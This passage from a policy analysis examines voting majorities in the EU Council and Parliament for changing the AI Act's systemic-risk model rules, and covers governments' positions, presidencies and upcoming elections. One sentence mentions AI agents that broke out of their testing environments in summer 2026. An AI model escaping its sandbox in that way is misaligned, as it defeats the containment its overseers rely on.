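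The timing is more awkward for a delegated act, because Parliament has only three months to object unless the period is extended. In 2024 it held no plenary sessions between 25 April and 16 July, a gap almost as long as that period. If the 2029 calendar were similar and the Commission adopted a new threshold in late April, the outgoing Parliament would have no session left in which to object, and the new one would have only a few days. Members who wanted more time to decide would have to secure the three-month extension. An objection would then need 361 votes in a Parliament that had only just begun its work.

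## Majorities in the Council

An amending law needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy can therefore block a law with one other state, and so can the 13 smallest states together. Blocking a delegated act is much harder, because 20 governments have to object. During the negotiations on the omnibus, France asked for a compute threshold of 10^26, but most governments were more concerned about the AI Office's powers over AI systems.

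### Counting states and people

Each government has one vote, and Article 16(4) of the Treaty on European Union sets the two conditions for a qualified majority. The Council updates the population figures every year. The shares below are rounded and based on the population in January 2025.

| State | Share of EU population |
|---|---|
| Germany | 18.6% |
| France | 15.2% |
| Italy | 13.1% |
| Spain | 10.9% |
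| Poland | 8.1% |
| Romania | 4.2% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% |
| The other 20 states together | 25.9% |

Thirteen governments can block a law by withholding their votes, because that leaves at most 14 in favour, one short of the 15 required. A smaller group can also block it if it includes at least four governments and represents more than 35% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

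If the Commission proposed to extend Article 55 to models that a company only uses internally, Germany, France and Italy could not block the law on their own. They represent 46.9% of the EU's population, so the other 24 states would fall well short of 65%, but the treaty requires at least four states to block a law. If Malta, with 0.1% of the population, joined the three, the law would fail. Germany and France have 33.8% between them, so without Italy they would need at least two other states to block it, for example Austria and Slovenia.

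If the Commission proposed to suspend Article 55, the 13 smallest states, from Malta up to Bulgaria, could block the proposal, although fewer than one in ten EU citizens live there. If one of them defected, the other 12 could not block it alone, because their combined population is too small. The 22 states outside the five largest have only 34.1% of the EU's population, so any blocking group with fewer than 13 members needs Germany, France, Italy, Spain or Poland.

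The Council often reaches consensus without a contested vote. Governments still count likely votes during negotiations, because a group close to a blocking minority can expect concessions.

### The higher bar for delegated acts

Under Article 290 TFEU, the Council can object to a delegated act by "a qualified majority", but the article does not specify which kind. Article 238(2) sets a reinforced majority for cases in which the Council does not act on a proposal from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief. This requires at least 72% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The reinforced majority applies here because a delegated act has already been adopted by the Commission and is therefore not a proposal. An objection needs at least 20 of the 27 governments.

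The institutions read the treaties this way too. When the Commission adopted its delegated act on nuclear energy and gas in 2022, it stated that at least 20 member states would have to object for the Council to block it. In 2019 the Council stopped a delegated act on communication between connected cars after 21 of the 28 governments at the time opposed it, exactly the number required.

The Council needs the same majority to revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold and, by the same logic, to prevent that power from renewing in 2029.

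| Decision in the Council | Governments needed | Population needed | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt an amending law | 15 | 65% | 13 states, or at least four with more than 35% of the population |
| Object to a delegated act or revoke the power behind it | 20 | 65% | Eight states, or states with more than 35% of the population |
| Ask the Commission to propose a law | 14 | None | 14 states |

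The 20-state rule protects the Commission whether it raises or lowers the compute threshold. If only the eight smallest states declined to object, a new threshold would take effect against the wishes of 19 governments representing 96.8% of the EU's population. Likelier cases also favour the Commission. If it raised the threshold, France, Germany and Austria alone could prevent an objection, because Article 238(2) does not require a blocking minority to include at least four states. If it lowered the threshold, France and Germany would need 18 more governments to stop it.

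| Group | Share of population | Can it block a law? | Can it prevent an objection to a delegated act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 33.8% | No | No |
| Germany, France and Italy | 46.9% | No, it needs a fourth state | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 47.0% | Yes | Yes |
| The eight smallest states | 3.2% | No | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Yes | Yes |

A government that wants a higher threshold should therefore try to persuade the Commission first. With the Commission's support, it needs only a few allies in the Council. To write a new figure into an amending law, it needs a majority in Parliament and the support of at least 14 other governments, or all of them if the Commission is opposed.

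Governments have more control over implementing acts. The committee that checks them normally votes by the 15-state rule, and a qualified majority against a draft stops it. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission still cannot adopt the draft if 14 or more governments vote against it, at least until it revises the text or appeals to a higher committee.

### The opposition of November 2023

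France, Germany and Italy, the three largest states, came close to testing their power in 2023. While Parliament and the Council were negotiating the original Act, they circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself.

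France and Germany each had an AI company to protect. France's Mistral was a few months old and had just released its first model, and Germany's hopes for a large language model rested on Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Both companies lobbied against strict rules.

On 9 December the negotiators nevertheless agreed on binding duties in two tiers. President Emmanuel Macron complained two days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer invent. France withheld its support until the end of January, but on 2 February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states endorsed the text.

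The three governments had enough population for a blocking minority but no committed fourth member. A veto would also have blocked the whole Act shortly before the European elections, including parts they wanted. Their resistance did win concessions, since the final text relied on codes of practice and gave open-source models lighter duties. Opponents of a bill that dealt only with Article 55 would have less reason to hold back, because they could block it without losing anything else.

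### France's request for a higher threshold

Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany both pushed for a higher threshold after the Act became law. In January 2026 the French government looked for allies to separate the urgent delay of the high-risk rules from the rest of the omnibus, to allow time for deeper changes to the Act. Other governments doubted that this was the best way forward, according to Bertuzzi's *France seeks to split AI Act delay from changes* (2026).

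A month later, France proposed in writing to amend Article 51(2) so that the presumption would begin at 10^26 operations. It argued that the current threshold no longer reflects the state of the art and imposes heavy obligations on models that present no proven systemic risk. The proposal appears in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which contains comments from 21 governments, due by 26 February, on a draft of the omnibus.

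None of the other 20 governments made the same request, and none asked for a lower threshold. Nobody proposed adding a duty to Article 55 or removing one. The document does not include the comments from Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Romania.

This does not show that 20 governments opposed a higher threshold. The draft they commented on did not change Article 51, and Germany referred back to a position paper of October 2025 and to earlier comments. In April 2026, Bertuzzi still wrote that "EU governments", in the plural, had urged an update.

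Several governments also wanted to keep the omnibus short. Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain its main objective. Finland opposed anything that could complicate the negotiations and push adoption closer to August. Belgium supported the ban on sexual deepfakes but did not want even that to delay the omnibus. France was asking for a politically sensitive change when its partners were in a hurry, and could find more support for it in a bill without such a deadline.

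### Germany's proposals on providers and testing

Germany's comments did not mention the threshold, but they could have affected the model rules just as much. Germany proposed adding to the Act that a company which fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission already applies this rule in its guidelines, but if the rule were in the Act, the Commission could no longer tighten it by publishing new guidelines.

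Germany also wanted the Act to state that a company does not become a provider merely by making a model available to other companies in the same group. A provider's duties would begin once the model left the group. This would help an industrial company that shares a model among its subsidiaries, but it could also help an AI lab that keeps its most capable model for internal use. Germany also suggested extending the exemption for pre-release research and testing to cover tests in real-world conditions, and clarifying that researchers who publish a general-purpose model as open source do not place it on the market.

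These proposals date from before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their testing environments, and Germany may have changed its view since. If it hasn't, Germany, the largest member state, would lean against a bill to bring unreleased models clearly under Article 55, and France would probably be critical of it too. The two would then need only a couple of smaller allies to block it.

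### Control over codes and guidelines

France and Germany both wanted governments to have more say over the Commission's supporting documents. France objected to removing the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, because it thought only the committee of member states guaranteed governments effective control. It thought an opinion from the AI Board offered much less. No other government commented on this change to Article 56, and France's objection failed.

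Germany proposed that the AI Board must approve every update to the Commission's guidelines, which would have given governments a veto over the quickest way to loosen or tighten the rules. If the board asked for an update, the Commission would have had three months to present a draft. The final law only requires the Commission to involve the board.

Both requests would have let governments block lenient interpretations as well as strict ones, so neither would clearly have loosened the rules, although France and Germany have mostly wanted lighter duties for their own companies. Austria made a similar but narrower request that the board be able to ask for updates to the guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release.

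### Resistance to a stronger AI Office

The AI Office's powers over AI systems drew far more comment than the model rules. Of the 21 governments, 15 commented on the new provisions that put the office in charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Some only asked for clarification, while others objected to the principle.

Austria was strongly opposed. It argued that independent national authorities must continue to supervise AI in policing, border control and the courts, and that an EU body could not meet the conditions for that role, especially one that is not independent of political functions. It also wanted the AI Office to meet the same requirements for independence and resources that the Act sets for national authorities. A government with this view might support a separate enforcement agency when the question comes up in 2029.

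Poland called the expansion of the office's powers its second priority in the negotiations. It warned that if only a few companies continued to develop models, most AI supervision could in effect move from national authorities to Brussels. The Netherlands expected the office's remit to grow for the opposite reason, that smaller organisations would find it easier to develop general-purpose models. Ireland first wanted to see whether the division of labour under the Digital Services Act had worked.

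Estonia objected that investigative powers and penalties are essential elements of a law, which the Commission may not define in an implementing act. The Netherlands also wanted the fines set in the Act and drafted an amendment to Article 101. It would have allowed fines of up to 7% of turnover for providers of banned AI systems under the AI Office's supervision and left the maximum for models at 3%.

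Germany was more supportive. It considered it important for the AI Office to oversee the AI systems of companies that provide systemic-risk models, except systems in regulated products, but was sceptical of centralising much more. Poland also suggested stricter supervision. It wanted to stop companies from avoiding the office by placing their model and product in separate legal entities, and asked for close coordination with cybersecurity authorities.

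None of these governments proposed taking the supervision of general-purpose models away from the Commission, but their resistance suggests that even some countries that want strict rules would oppose a bill to give the AI Office more powers. A bill that added a duty to Article 55 without changing who enforces it would avoid that dispute.

### Which governments might resist weaker rules

A single government's comments can call for both looser and stricter rules. France asked for a higher threshold and less paperwork for systems that are not high-risk, but also for stricter cybersecurity requirements and a ban on AI systems designed to produce sexual deepfakes. On the first draft of the omnibus, the governments together were moving towards a stricter text than the Commission's, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*.

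The dispute over labelling AI-generated content gives some idea of who might resist a delay to Article 55. The Commission had proposed giving providers whose systems were already on the market six more months to comply. Austria, Belgium, Greece, Poland and Spain opposed the extension, and Poland called it a red line. The five have 26.0% of the EU's population, too little for a blocking minority. With Italy they would have 39.1%, which would be enough.

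The final law gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the labelling rules, two months less than the Commission had wanted. Parliament had also pushed for a shorter extension, so the change was not due to the five governments alone. Their position on labels also doesn't show how they would vote on systemic-risk models. Poland mainly argued that voters and fact-checkers need to recognise synthetic content, which has little to do with safety testing.

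### Leaders' statements and national interests

National leaders have mostly spoken about the Act as a whole or the high-risk rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron promised simpler rules and said that Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. In June 2025 Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause, because parts of the Act were due to apply before common standards existed. At a summit in Berlin that November, France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules.

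The omnibus has since met most of these demands, and the same leaders hardly mentioned Article 55, so it is risky to count them as votes against that article. Sweden has also held an election since Kristersson's statement.

France has the clearest national interest in the model rules because of Mistral, in which the French public investment bank Bpifrance holds shares. The Netherlands has also had an interest in them since September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested EUR 1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder. Germany has less at stake than in 2023 because Aleph Alpha has stopped competing with the largest language models. German manufacturers worry more about the high-risk rules, which may explain why machinery and medical devices take up so much of the German government's comments.

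OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all have European offices in Dublin, which bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue. Ireland also benefits from rules that let national authorities oversee the companies based in their country. But it can't be counted on to vote for weaker duties. In February it supported the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent, which the American companies also have to follow.

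Most other governments have no developer near the threshold. Their companies buy systemic-risk models, and their hospitals or power grids may need protection from them. These governments have little to lose from stricter duties, but they also have little reason to use up political influence on them.

Some governments are seeking an international solution. Finland has joined Norway, which is outside the EU and has no vote in the Council, in an initiative for an international AI safety body. Virkkunen said the Commission is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarised in November. A government can support such efforts and still oppose new duties in Article 55, perhaps because it wants American and Chinese companies to accept the same limits first. If the talks led to a binding treaty, the Council would have to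 approve it before the EU could join.

### What the rotating presidency controls

The Council presidency rotates among the member governments every six months. The government holding it chairs most Council meetings, sets the agenda, drafts the compromise texts and negotiates with Parliament on behalf of all 27 governments. It has no extra vote and needs the other governments' backing for any deal.

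Cyprus held the presidency during the omnibus negotiations and moved quickly. The presidency's first explanatory note, dated 23 January 2026, proposed the fixed dates for the high-risk rules that ended up in the law. It also proposed putting the AI Office's investigative powers in the Act itself instead of leaving them to an implementing act. The second draft was up for discussion at a meeting on 18 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and the third on 9 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026). Governments agreed on their mandate on 13 March.

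The ambassadors confirmed the negotiators' deal with Parliament on 13 May. They authorised the presidency to write to Parliament that the Council would accept the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

A presidency can also delay a decision by giving the subject little time on the agenda. This matters most for a delegated act, because the period for objections is short. But the Council's rules of procedure require the presidency to open a vote if a majority of the governments demand one.

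| Presidency | Term | Relevant dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | July to December 2026 | The Commission's first inquiries under its new enforcement powers |
| Lithuania | January to June 2027 | No fixed date, but a new threshold could come in this period |
| Greece | July to December 2027 | Deadline for older models on 2 August 2027 |
| Italy | January to June 2028 | None |
| Latvia | July to December 2028 | The Commission's 2028 reports, and its report on its delegated powers |
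| Luxembourg | January to June 2029 | Deadline to oppose the renewal of those powers, and the European elections |
| Netherlands | July to December 2029 | First review of the whole Act |

If the Commission adopted a new threshold in June 2027, the Council presidency would pass from Lithuania to Greece a few weeks into the objection period, and much of the remaining time would fall in the summer break. Governments that wanted to gather 20 votes to object would almost certainly need the extension.

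The presidency is losing the chair of the AI Board. Ireland chaired the November meeting, where the board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years, Uuk reports. The rules will apply from the next meeting. A two-year chair can follow a revision of the guidelines or the code of practice from beginning to end, which a six-month presidency could not do.

### National elections in 2027 and after

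Four of the five largest member states are due to hold national elections in 2027. France elects a president in the spring, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. Spain has to hold a parliamentary election by August, Poland in the autumn and Italy by the end of the year. The four have 47.3% of the EU's population, enough to block any law if all four governments opposed it.

A new president might not change France's position on the threshold, since a successor from any party would have reason to help Mistral. The election could have more effect on France's position on Article 55 itself. Marine Le Pen's National Rally belongs to the Patriots for Europe group in Parliament, which thought the omnibus did not simplify the Act enough. But a president from that party would need a government willing to take the same position, because ministers cast France's vote in the Council.

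In Spain and Poland, a shift to the right would probably weaken the group that resisted later labelling rules. The two countries supply 19 of the group's 26 percentage points, so without them Austria, Belgium and Greece would have only 7%. In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's party already sits with the European Conservatives and Reformists, so a change of government could move the country in the other direction. The winner of Italy's election will take over the Council presidency in January 2028, possibly only weeks after the vote.

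Germany is due to vote in early 2029, a few months before the European elections. The new governments will then help choose the next Commission, which will decide whether to propose changes to the Act after the 2029 review. Each government nominates a commissioner, and the heads of state and government propose the Commission's president to Parliament. To propose a president, they need 20 states with 65% of the population, the same majority as for an objection to a delegated act.
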